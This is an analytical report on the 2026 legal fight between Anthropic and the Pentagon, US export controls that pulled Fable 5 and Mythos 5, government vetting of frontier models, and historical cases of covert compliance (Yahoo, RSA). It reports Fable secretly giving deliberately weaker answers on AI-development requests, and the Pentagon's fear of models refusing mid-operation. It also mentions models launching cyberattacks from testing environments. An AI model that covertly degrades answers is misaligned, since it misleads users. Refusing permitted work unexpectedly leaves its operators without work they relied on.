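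She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, because the company learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. With earlier notice, it could have corrected a basic error by Michael, who had written that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The company has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government later stopped defending the claim.

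Finally, Lin held that the designation did not meet the terms of Section 3252, because a supplier that openly insists on a contract term is not secretly sabotaging a system, and because the record showed no real consideration of milder measures. Pentagon regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but the assessment came from Michael, the official negotiating the contract with the lab.

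Lin's final order leaves the Pentagon free to choose a supplier other than Anthropic, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. She also rejected the company's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers as President.

### The ruling in Washington

The appeals court had been less receptive from the start. In April it refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case continued. As MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a conflict. At the May hearing, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

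The same two judges formed the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on 25 September, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joining it. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Katsas found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under the statute. He relied on the restrictions Anthropic builds into its models, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way.

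Katsas disagreed with Lin about the government's motive. He concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. He also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law covers suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data or otherwise manipulate it, and the law's history concerns hostile states. She did not think the law applied to a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

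The judges disagree largely over how broadly to read "otherwise manipulate". On its own, the phrase could describe a developer that trains a model to refuse work its customer wants. But it follows a list that begins with sabotage, which suggests Congress had hostile or hidden acts in mind. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words describe different threats. Henderson's reading seems better suited to a law about supply chain security, although the words "any person" give Katsas more room than Lin had under Section 3252.

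The two rulings are partly compatible, because they apply different statutes and Lin was also reviewing a boycott that nobody defended as lawful. They are much harder to reconcile on motive, which matters for other labs because a company that refuses a contract term will often want to explain why. Under Lin's reasoning, the government may not punish the company for that explanation, because it is protected speech, but under Katsas's, the government can exclude the company for the refusal itself, and a public explanation does little to protect it.

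On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when nothing suggests hostility or a bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade association, had already warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

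The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

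### The military's case for exclusion

An army that plans an operation around a model has to know the model will work once the operation begins. If Claude refused an instruction at the wrong moment, soldiers could die before anyone found a replacement. Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

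Testing reduces this danger but cannot remove it. Nobody can tell what a model will refuse by inspecting its internal numbers, so testers have to guess which situations will arise, and a commander may ask for something they never tried. For the same reason, it is hard to rule out a deliberate change by the developer. According to Lawfare, the government's lawyers worried about undisclosed guardrails that would enforce Anthropic's private view of morality. A company that believes some military uses are wrong has a stronger reason to train such refusals into its next model than a supplier with no opinion.

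Cancelling Anthropic's own contracts might not solve the problem, because other companies build Claude into software they sell to the Pentagon, which might not always know where the model is running. A designation also covers these subcontracts.

The government can also argue that if Hegseth was wrong about Anthropic, the harm was one company's lost money, which is much less serious than the failed operation that might result if he was right and a court overruled him. Officials have to make such predictions before there is proof, and the government's lawyers argued in their brief, quoted by Law & Crime, that judicial deference to these judgements should be "at its apex". Even an analysis in Lawfare that found serious legal problems with the designation accepted that Claude raised some concerning questions about vendor reliability.

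These are good reasons to buy a different model but weaker reasons to call Anthropic a security threat. The two contractual exclusions could not stop a running model. Trained refusals are a real risk, but every major lab trains its models to refuse some things, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. The filters that OpenAI says it runs for the Pentagon seem to be a more direct way to interrupt an operation than anything Anthropic had.

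The government's conduct also suggests that it was less afraid than it claimed. It gave itself six months to keep using a supposedly dangerous model, during what it called active military operations. An orderly transition takes some time, but six more months of use is hard to reconcile with an emergency too urgent for Anthropic to have a hearing first.

A narrower rule could have dealt with much of the risk. In June 2026 Trump issued a memo that required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. That rule addresses sudden failure directly and applies to every supplier. The risk of failed operations doesn't explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army could not use it to write advertisements.

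### What Anthropic lost and gained

The losses Anthropic can document are much smaller than those it feared. Before Lin's first order, one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it, and some investors had similar concerns.

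Anthropic told the court that if all the measures took effect, it would lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. It expected this to cut its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". By September, Reuters was reporting the company's claim that the designation had already cost it billions in lost business. The claim may be true, since it is hard to document lost sales to customers who never signed a contract, but the evidence before Lin supports only a forecast of losses in the billions.

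Anthropic's total revenue nevertheless grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. Revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the designation, and by about 47% in the third. The full two-year value of the July 2025 agreement was little more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in that third quarter.

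Some consumers rewarded Anthropic's refusal. On 28 February, as OpenAI's Pentagon deal became public, American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% from the day before and downloads of Claude rose by 51%, the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated. Claude also reached the top of Apple's American chart of free apps. These figures, reported by TechCrunch, show an immediate reaction but not how long it lasted. When few people normally delete an app, a small number of extra uninstalls can produce a large percentage rise. Anthropic also earns most of its money from businesses rather than consumers.

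Businesses were buying more AI in general, and Anthropic released stronger models during the year, so its growth should not be credited to the dispute. Its revenue might have grown faster without the designation, or without the separate export directive in June that made it suspend two models.

The revenue figures are also weak evidence of what the government's full set of measures would have done, because Lin suspended most of them after a month. She made this point when the government cited Anthropic's growth as evidence that the company had suffered no harm. Hegseth's contractor ban was potentially the most damaging measure. Taken literally, it would have stopped Amazon and Google, which both sell to the military, from renting Anthropic the computers it needs to train and run Claude. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no authority for the ban, but a company could run out of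 money or computing power before a court reached that conclusion.

### Which other labs could afford to refuse

Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer because most of its customers were elsewhere. A start-up that builds mainly for the military could not, and it might never reach a hearing like the one where a judge called Anthropic's exclusion unlawful. Anthropic could also pay for two lawsuits at once and attract prominent allies. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from retired military officers, 149 former judges, and OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity.

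Larger companies have more money but also more government business to lose. Google and Microsoft sell the government cloud storage, email and office software as well as AI. An agency annoyed by a refusal over AI could reduce its spending on any of these, and it would be hard to prove why. Qwest claimed that it lost classified work after refusing the NSA, and that claim is still disputed decades later. Anthropic had unusually good evidence because Trump and Hegseth announced their reasons on social media. A more careful official could award the next contract to another company without mentioning the refusal.

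A lab preparing to sell shares to the public has another reason to avoid a fight with the government. Investors may dislike owning part of a company that the government has called a danger to national security, even if its growth reassures them. According to Reuters, Anthropic complained that the designation had damaged its reputation before its planned stock market listing.

The fear extends to companies that were not involved. Trade associations told Lin that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and worried that the government could treat them the same way. A lab in that position might drop an objection before negotiations begin, and nobody outside the company would know that it had wanted a limit.

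### How a willing rival weakens a refusal

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors" that had never raised the company's concerns. He soon had evidence for this, because OpenAI reached its agreement on the day of the deadline and other companies followed.

Each deal made Claude easier for the government to replace. When a lab refuses, the government loses only the advantage that lab's model has over the best one it can get on its own terms, and has the trouble of switching. That loss was substantial early in 2026 but had shrunk by September, once the department had moved most of its classified work.

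A lab's refusal also achieves less if a rival accepts. If the Pentagon can use another model for the same purpose, the refusal keeps the lab's own product out of that work but does not prevent the work. Executives can then tell themselves that refusing would only hand the contract to a less careful competitor. This argument is sometimes correct, but every lab can make it about the others, and if they all act on it, none of them will refuse.

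Still, Anthropic's refusal had some effect on its rivals' terms. OpenAI might not have faced a backlash and amended its contract if Anthropic had quietly signed. A refusal can therefore make agreeing more damaging to a competitor, at least while the public is following the dispute.

A lab is in a stronger position when it has something its rivals cannot offer. In April 2026, a month after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work. Senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it, and the press reported that it was already being deployed by NASA and by the NSA, which is part of the department that had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. The government could replace Claude for general work within months, but it evidently did not want to wait for a competitor to match Mythos.

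## Government influence on who gets a model and what it refuses the public

Buying a model lets a government decide only how its own staff use it. A government can also affect the public's use, by helping a lab decide which requests to refuse or by restricting who may use the model. American officials did both in 2025 and 2026, first giving a lab expert advice on what to refuse and later issuing an order that took two of its models off the market.

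### A filter for nuclear weapons questions

A lab cannot easily tell whether its model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because the people who could recognise a dangerous answer work with secrets they are not allowed to share. Anthropic worked on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude for dangerous answers in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of indicators that distinguish conversations about building a weapon from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which it announced in 2025.

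Anthropic and the agency still had to test the classifier. The agency could not reveal its secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they used invented prompts based on examples from the agency, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and the agency checked whether the labels were right.

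The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones, so it labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts concerned weapons and roughly 80 were benign. With so few benign prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.6%. Even at a much lower rate, most alarms could be false, as with threats of violence.

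Anthropic then tried the classifier on a share of real conversations, and it wrongly flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

Outsiders cannot fully check any of this. Anthropic's account leaves out the indicators and the test prompts, which could help someone evade the filter. Secrecy law might also prevent a researcher who got a plausible design out of Claude from publishing the evidence. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* recounts the 1976 case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information. The government classified his work under the Atomic Energy Act, making it illegal to distribute.

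Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the project security theatre. She argues that if Claude never saw nuclear secrets in training, the classifier has no secrets to protect. But the Phillips case suggests that a model might also help someone combine public facts into something dangerous. Only people with security clearances, however, can judge how much Claude would help.

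Anthropic gave up little independence in this project. The agency advised on what to look for, but Anthropic ran the classifier and did not share its users' chats.

### The June 2026 order on vetting

In June 2026 the government began to intervene in the release of particular models. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June.

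| Measure | Legal basis | Notice to the lab | Published explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order on vetting, 2 June | The President's authority over federal agencies, with no duty on labs | Weeks of consultation | The full text, though the test for which models it covers is classified |
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Export control law | About four hours between the first contact and the letter | None with the order, and the press published the letter four days later |
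| Clearance of Mythos 5 for some users, 26 June | The same export controls | Followed two weeks of talks | A brief statement from the Commerce Department, without criteria |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | None cited, since it was a request | Not public | OpenAI's launch announcement |

Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A lab can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it shares the model with "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30-day limit applies only to the time before the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence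 for new models.

A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks whether a cyber review needs 30 days or whether this was "simply the period that proved negotiable".

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but noted how much government machinery it created. Agencies had 60 days to design the details. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Leicht reports that the administration then refused to publish the resulting framework. A lab's customers and critics therefore cannot read the rules for applying the order.

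### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government required Anthropic to withdraw both models. Officials contacted the company at 1 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, and gave it 90 minutes to comply because of an unspecified national security threat, according to a source cited in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026). The source also said the government had already tested Fable and approved its release.

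The US government sent Anthropic a formal letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement applied in the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the requirement as the first known use of American export controls on a particular AI model.

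The letter did not explain the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a possible way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic considered the flaw minor and said other public models could do the same things.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and acted only after the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both versions. A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The accounts are at least partly compatible, because a company given 90 minutes to withdraw its main product might well ask for details first, and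 officials might take that as a refusal.

The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the flaw was. The company found that much weaker models could reproduce the worst result in the report. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government had made its own assessment of the risk. When members pressed him on who had done it, he cited the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that CAISI's researchers considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government has not published an assessment that would resolve the contradiction.

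The legal basis was also weak. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department has often used such letters to stop chip sales to China. This letter applied to foreigners of every nationality, although the rule it cited covers military intelligence users in only a few countries, including Russia and China.

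It is unclear whether using a model counts as an export. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a prompt never receives the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could reply that a foreign lab can extract some of the technology by training its own model on enough of Fable's answers. The essay questions this argument because people can also reconstruct source code from ordinary software with enough effort, yet the rules do not treat releasing that software to a foreigner as an export.

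Rozenshtein found the authority more plausible, at least for answers that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, since the rules cover information needed to use controlled tools. But he noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover remote access. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, said the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all, Gizmodo reported.

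Anthropic complied with the export controls before arguing against them. It had little choice, because keeping Fable running while it waited for a court would have risked penalties under export law. Another company sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later.

Congress also had trouble getting answers. Two Democrats and two Republicans asked in a letter whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the restriction (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that no other department had reviewed the decision. Ordinary export licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but he said an "is informed" letter does not need their approval.

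### What Anthropic agreed to

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The department's letter mentioned no change for Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). The model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials worried mainly about who was using it. Officials lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

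By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocked the reported workaround in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic had maintained throughout that the behaviour was not dangerous, so Fable's users got a stricter model because of a risk the company considered minor.

Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. The company had already been doing some of this voluntarily for nearly two years, but it made the promises just after the government had shown that it could remove Anthropic's best model from the market in an afternoon. The law firm Spencer Fane warned in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the terms needed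 careful scrutiny even though the immediate crisis was over.

The directive also made coming forward less voluntary for other labs. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

### Approved customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

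Without waiting for an order, OpenAI showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 Sol in advance and, at the officials' request, began with a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that about 20 customers had approval and that OpenAI did not name any of them at first.

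The June order mentions working with officials to choose partners, but the agencies had not finished designing its framework. Quartz (2026) judged that the arrangement went beyond the voluntary review because the government curated the list of customers. OpenAI objected in its announcement that the arrangement should not "become the long-term default", since it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. OpenAI accepted it because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release, which came in July after CAISI evaluated the model.

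OpenAI was still free enough to disclose the request and criticise it on the day of the launch. It was less free to refuse, because two weeks earlier a rival had lost its newest models within hours, and even a polite request now carried an obvious threat.

### Hidden limits and the origin of a refusal

Fable's launch had already raised the separate question of whether users could tell that a limit existed. The technical document released with the model disclosed that it would give deliberately weaker answers to requests about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Users would not know when this happened. Fortune (2026) explained that requests restricted under the cybersecurity and biology limits were instead passed openly to a less powerful model.

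After two days of criticism, Anthropic said it would make the AI development limits visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it told WIRED, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the limits altogether. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote that under the new policy Anthropic will tell people when it rejects or downgrades their requests over national security concerns.

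No public evidence suggests that the government asked for the hidden limits, but the same method would suit officials who wanted to influence a model discreetly. Users can see a refusal and complain or try another company, but someone who gets a slightly worse answer may conclude that the model is not very good at the task.

Even when a model visibly refuses a request, the public can rarely tell who wanted the refusal. Anthropic itself chose Fable's original cybersecurity limits and deliberately made them broad enough to block many harmless requests, but the stricter classifier of late June resulted from the government's intervention. A lab may also restrict a model because it expects officials to object, even if no one has asked it to. Leicht thinks labs already cooperate partly because they fear what the administration would do if they didn't, though he adds that many are also alarmed by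 their own products.

Dates can help show whether a lab chose a limit itself. A limit that was in its published policy before it had any contact with officials was probably its own choice, while one that appeared days after an order probably was not. Outsiders could also send a model the same harmless prompts every week and record which ones it refuses. If refusals on one subject suddenly increased without a new model or a published reason, outsiders would have grounds to question the lab. The increase would not prove that a government was responsible, because the lab might have found a new kind of misuse.

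A written request from an official would be much stronger evidence, and labs could publish counts of such requests, as they do for government requests for user data. Restrictions made in anticipation are the hardest to identify because there is no request. The best evidence would be internal messages in which managers discussed how officials might react. A lab might also restrict a model that had passed the lab's own safety tests. OpenAI said Sol did not reach the highest cyber risk level in its safety framework, yet released it to only a few customers. If the company had not disclosed the government's request, outsiders would probably have assumed that the caution was OpenAI's own decision.

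### The request about British testers

The British government's AI Security Institute had been one of the few outside bodies to examine American models before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both bodies access at several stages of development. The British institute had also tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

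In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until a US review, according to a Politico report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The reported aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the labs shared the models with partners. The report appeared five days before the White House accord of 29 September and mentioned no legal basis for the request. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented.

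The concern is plausible because a model that can find unknown software flaws may endanger American systems as soon as anyone outside the lab can use it, and each test site adds a place from which it could escape. Leicht mentions cyberattacks that Anthropic's models launched from the British institute's testing environments.

The request was for a delay, so its effect depends on how long the American review lasts and whether the lab then waits for the British results. If the lab releases the model right after the American review, any dangerous flaw the British testers find later can't be fixed before the public has the model. The lab also loses an early second opinion from a body that does not answer to Washington. CAISI may be just as competent, but it belongs to the department that issued the Fable directive and could come under pressure to support a decision its superiors had already made.

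According to RUSI's commentary, private evaluators will need deeper access as models become more sophisticated, but labs and governments still disagree about what adequate access means. The commentary contrasts the classified US threshold with the EU's AI Act, which publicly sets out the AI Office's powers to request documents and evaluate models. A European evaluator can at least cite those rules when a lab refuses access. A lab that has promised the US government first access to a model may then have to choose between the US and the EU.

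### Security and political selection

The security case for limiting access is strong for models like Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If such a model went on sale to everyone immediately, attackers and defenders would get it on the same day. A hospital might need weeks to install a patch, and an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Giving early access to the companies that maintain important software lets them fix some of the flaws before attackers can use the model.

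Government selection sometimes replaces a company's selection rather than an open market. Anthropic had already chosen its own partners for Mythos, and voters had no say in that choice. Officials may also know from classified intelligence which systems an enemy is targeting. Amodei argued in June that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find too dangerous, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

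The government published no criteria for choosing who would get a model early, even though a bank or software company that gets a better model weeks before its competitors has a commercial advantage. A company that had criticised the administration and failed to get access could not find out why. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, described the arrangement as having "No law. No process. No oversight." RUSI's commentary adds that labs also want the government's favour, because trusted status can bring them business, so each is in a weak position when it negotiates alone.

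There is no public evidence that officials rejected a customer for political reasons. It is less clear whether politics influenced their treatment of Anthropic. Hegseth celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon was right to break with the company, and the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to comparable models. But two weeks later it restricted OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the administration, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic after 18 days. This looks more like alarmed officials improvising than a planned campaign, though existing hostility may have made them quicker to act.

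Officials can still use improvised powers for political ends later. Leicht points out that officials with 30 days to examine a model can delay its release without forbidding it, by taking longer over the tests or returning a call on Monday instead of Friday. The delay would look like ordinary caution, and a lab might drop a public criticism or agree to exclude a customer to avoid it.

Access controls may also achieve less if foreign customers replace American labs' models with ones the Commerce Department could not switch off. Users in allied countries lost Fable overnight along with everyone else, and RUSI's commentary predicts that such episodes will encourage governments to build their own models or turn to Chinese ones they can run themselves.

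Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte have proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would give independent evaluators a larger role. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He may be right that detailed rules would adapt slowly to new models. The exact capability that triggers a review may need to stay secret, but the criteria for choosing customers do not. An attacker would learn very little from a published rule that put hospitals, power companies and the maintainers of widely used software first, and a rejected applicant could cite the rule in an appeal.

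## Changes inside the lab: secrecy, staff and safety work

A lab that supports a model on a classified network needs employees with security clearances. In *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, the economics blogger Dubach (2026) puts the average wait for a clearance at 243 days, or up to a year for the most sensitive access with a polygraph test. The United States normally clears only its own citizens, which excludes many of the researchers that labs recruit from abroad. Dubach expects any lab serious about this work to build a parallel organisation with its own hiring, premises and security rules.

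### Safety research on a classified network

Under the *need-to-know* rule, people with a security clearance may read material at their level only if they also have a reason to see that particular material. An engineer who helps one military office with its model may therefore know nothing about how another office uses the same model. Cleared staff also sign secrecy agreements that bind them for life.

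These rules limit what a spy can learn by recruiting one employee. But they also hinder safety research, which depends on researchers comparing failures. If a public chatbot gives a dangerous answer, a researcher can read the conversation, ask colleagues whether they have seen anything similar, reproduce the fault and retrain the model.

Suppose a model on a classified network invents a detail in an intelligence summary. An analyst first has to notice the error and report it. A cleared researcher may then read the exchange, but cannot copy it to the lab's ordinary systems, where most of the people who train the model work. The researcher has to describe the fault without the secret details, and colleagues have to invent prompts that might trigger it, much as Anthropic did when it tested its nuclear classifier. If the fault depends on those details, the colleagues may never reproduce it.

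The lab's safety team could then overestimate how reliable the model is, because the team learns mainly from failures that ordinary customers encounter. Military users may give the model quite different documents and tasks, and their mistakes can kill people.

OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem by promising to keep cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". It has not said how many there will be, what they will be allowed to read or how they will pass on what they learn. The Defense Department also plans a working group with the leading labs and cloud providers. If its members have clearances, they could compare failures that they are not allowed to discuss in public.

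Dubach also links defence work to the labs' retreat from open research. OpenAI released the code for its first GPT model but withheld GPT-4's architecture in 2023. However, OpenAI had become secretive years before its classified agreement, so the dates only weakly support the link, and commercial competition is a simpler explanation. Defence money may even increase research overall. Dubach cites a 2025 study by Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, which found that a 10% rise in government-funded defence research led to 5–6% more private research in the same industry. He worries more about what that research is for and whether outsiders can use the results.

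The labs still depend little on government money. By Dubach's figures, government work brings in about 5% of OpenAI's revenue and 2% of Anthropic's, compared with 92.5% at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

### Yahoo's email scanner

In 2015 Yahoo's email engineers installed a program to comply with a classified government directive, according to Reuters' *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions* (2016). The program searched all incoming mail for a set of characters that intelligence officials had supplied, and stored the matching messages for them to retrieve. Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and its general counsel, Ron Bell, had left the security team out. When the team found the program that May, a few weeks after it was installed, they thought hackers had broken in.

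Alex Stamos, the head of security, resigned when he learned that Mayer had approved the program. He told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored emails. A security review before installation might have caught the flaw, but the people who would have done it did not know the program existed.

Mayer and other executives complied partly because they expected to lose in court, Reuters' sources said. This is plausible, since Yahoo had lost its challenge to earlier surveillance orders in 2008. Some employees thought the company could have won this time, but lawyers who knew the FISA court were divided. Some thought Yahoo could have objected to the breadth of the search and to having to write new software for it, while others saw nothing to stop the court from ordering a search for a term instead of an account.

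Yahoo at first said only that it was "a law abiding company". WBUR's *Yahoo Scanned All Users' Incoming Emails For U.S. Government* (2016) noted that Yahoo then called Reuters' report "misleading". Yahoo also said that the scanning Reuters described did not exist on its systems, which left open whether it had existed in 2015.

The evidence that Yahoo scanned users' email is fairly strong, although the directive remains secret. Reuters relied on unnamed people, two of them former employees. The Christian Science Monitor's *Yahoo secretly scanned emails for US government* cites three former employees and a fourth person, so the count seems to have changed between versions of the story. The New York Times and Motherboard published their own reports within days, and Tom's Guide's *Yahoo Spied On User Emails for US Government* added them to its coverage. The Times reported that Yahoo had adapted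 an existing filter for spam and child-abuse images, while Motherboard's sources described something cruder and more dangerous. There is therefore more doubt about how the program worked than about whether it ran. The account of how Yahoo bypassed its security team still comes mainly from former employees.

### RSA's random-number generator

RSA, a security company, sold encryption tools that other firms built into their products. In the 1990s it led the industry's campaign against the Clipper Chip. Reuters reported in December 2013 that RSA had later accepted $10 million to make an NSA formula the default random-number generator in BSafe, its toolkit for developers. The payment was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year.

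Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The NSA's formula, Dual Elliptic Curve, uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. At each step, the generator multiplies Q by a secret number to produce its output, and P by the same number to produce its next secret state. If whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q, they can multiply the output by *d* to get the next state. After seeing a short stretch of output, they can predict everything that follows.

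Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007, and Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 effectively confirmed that the NSA had used it. Nobody can tell from P and Q alone whether someone knows *d*, so the generator would have passed ordinary tests.

Former employees said nobody at RSA raised the alarm because business leaders, not technologists, handled the deal. Many of the top engineers had already left, and the research group that once worked closely on BSafe was "basically gone". The NSA then persuaded NIST, the federal standards agency, to approve the formula by citing its early use inside the government.

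RSA said it had never made a contract "with the intention of weakening" its products. It said it had chosen the default in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in improving encryption, and had relied on NIST to judge the concerns raised in 2007. Several employees told Reuters that officials had misled the company. According to a commentary from Princeton CITP, RSA probably did not know about the flaw when it signed, but there seemed to be no good explanation for keeping the formula as the default for six years after the 2007 concerns, since NIST had listed it only as one of several options.

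RSA made the formula its default. The payment is less certain, because the claim comes from two unnamed sources who knew the contract. RSA's denial concerned the purpose of the deal and did not address the money. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, wrote that RSA "sort of denies" the story and that the matter is "not really clear". According to Computerworld, RSA publicly announced a BSafe deal with the NSA in 2006, when researchers were already questioning the formula.

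An AI lab could repeat RSA's mistake without bad intent. If an agency offered it a filter or training examples that only cleared people could inspect, the lab would need cleared specialists skilled enough to find a hidden flaw and senior enough to refuse the offer.

### Google's staff from Project Maven to the union ballot

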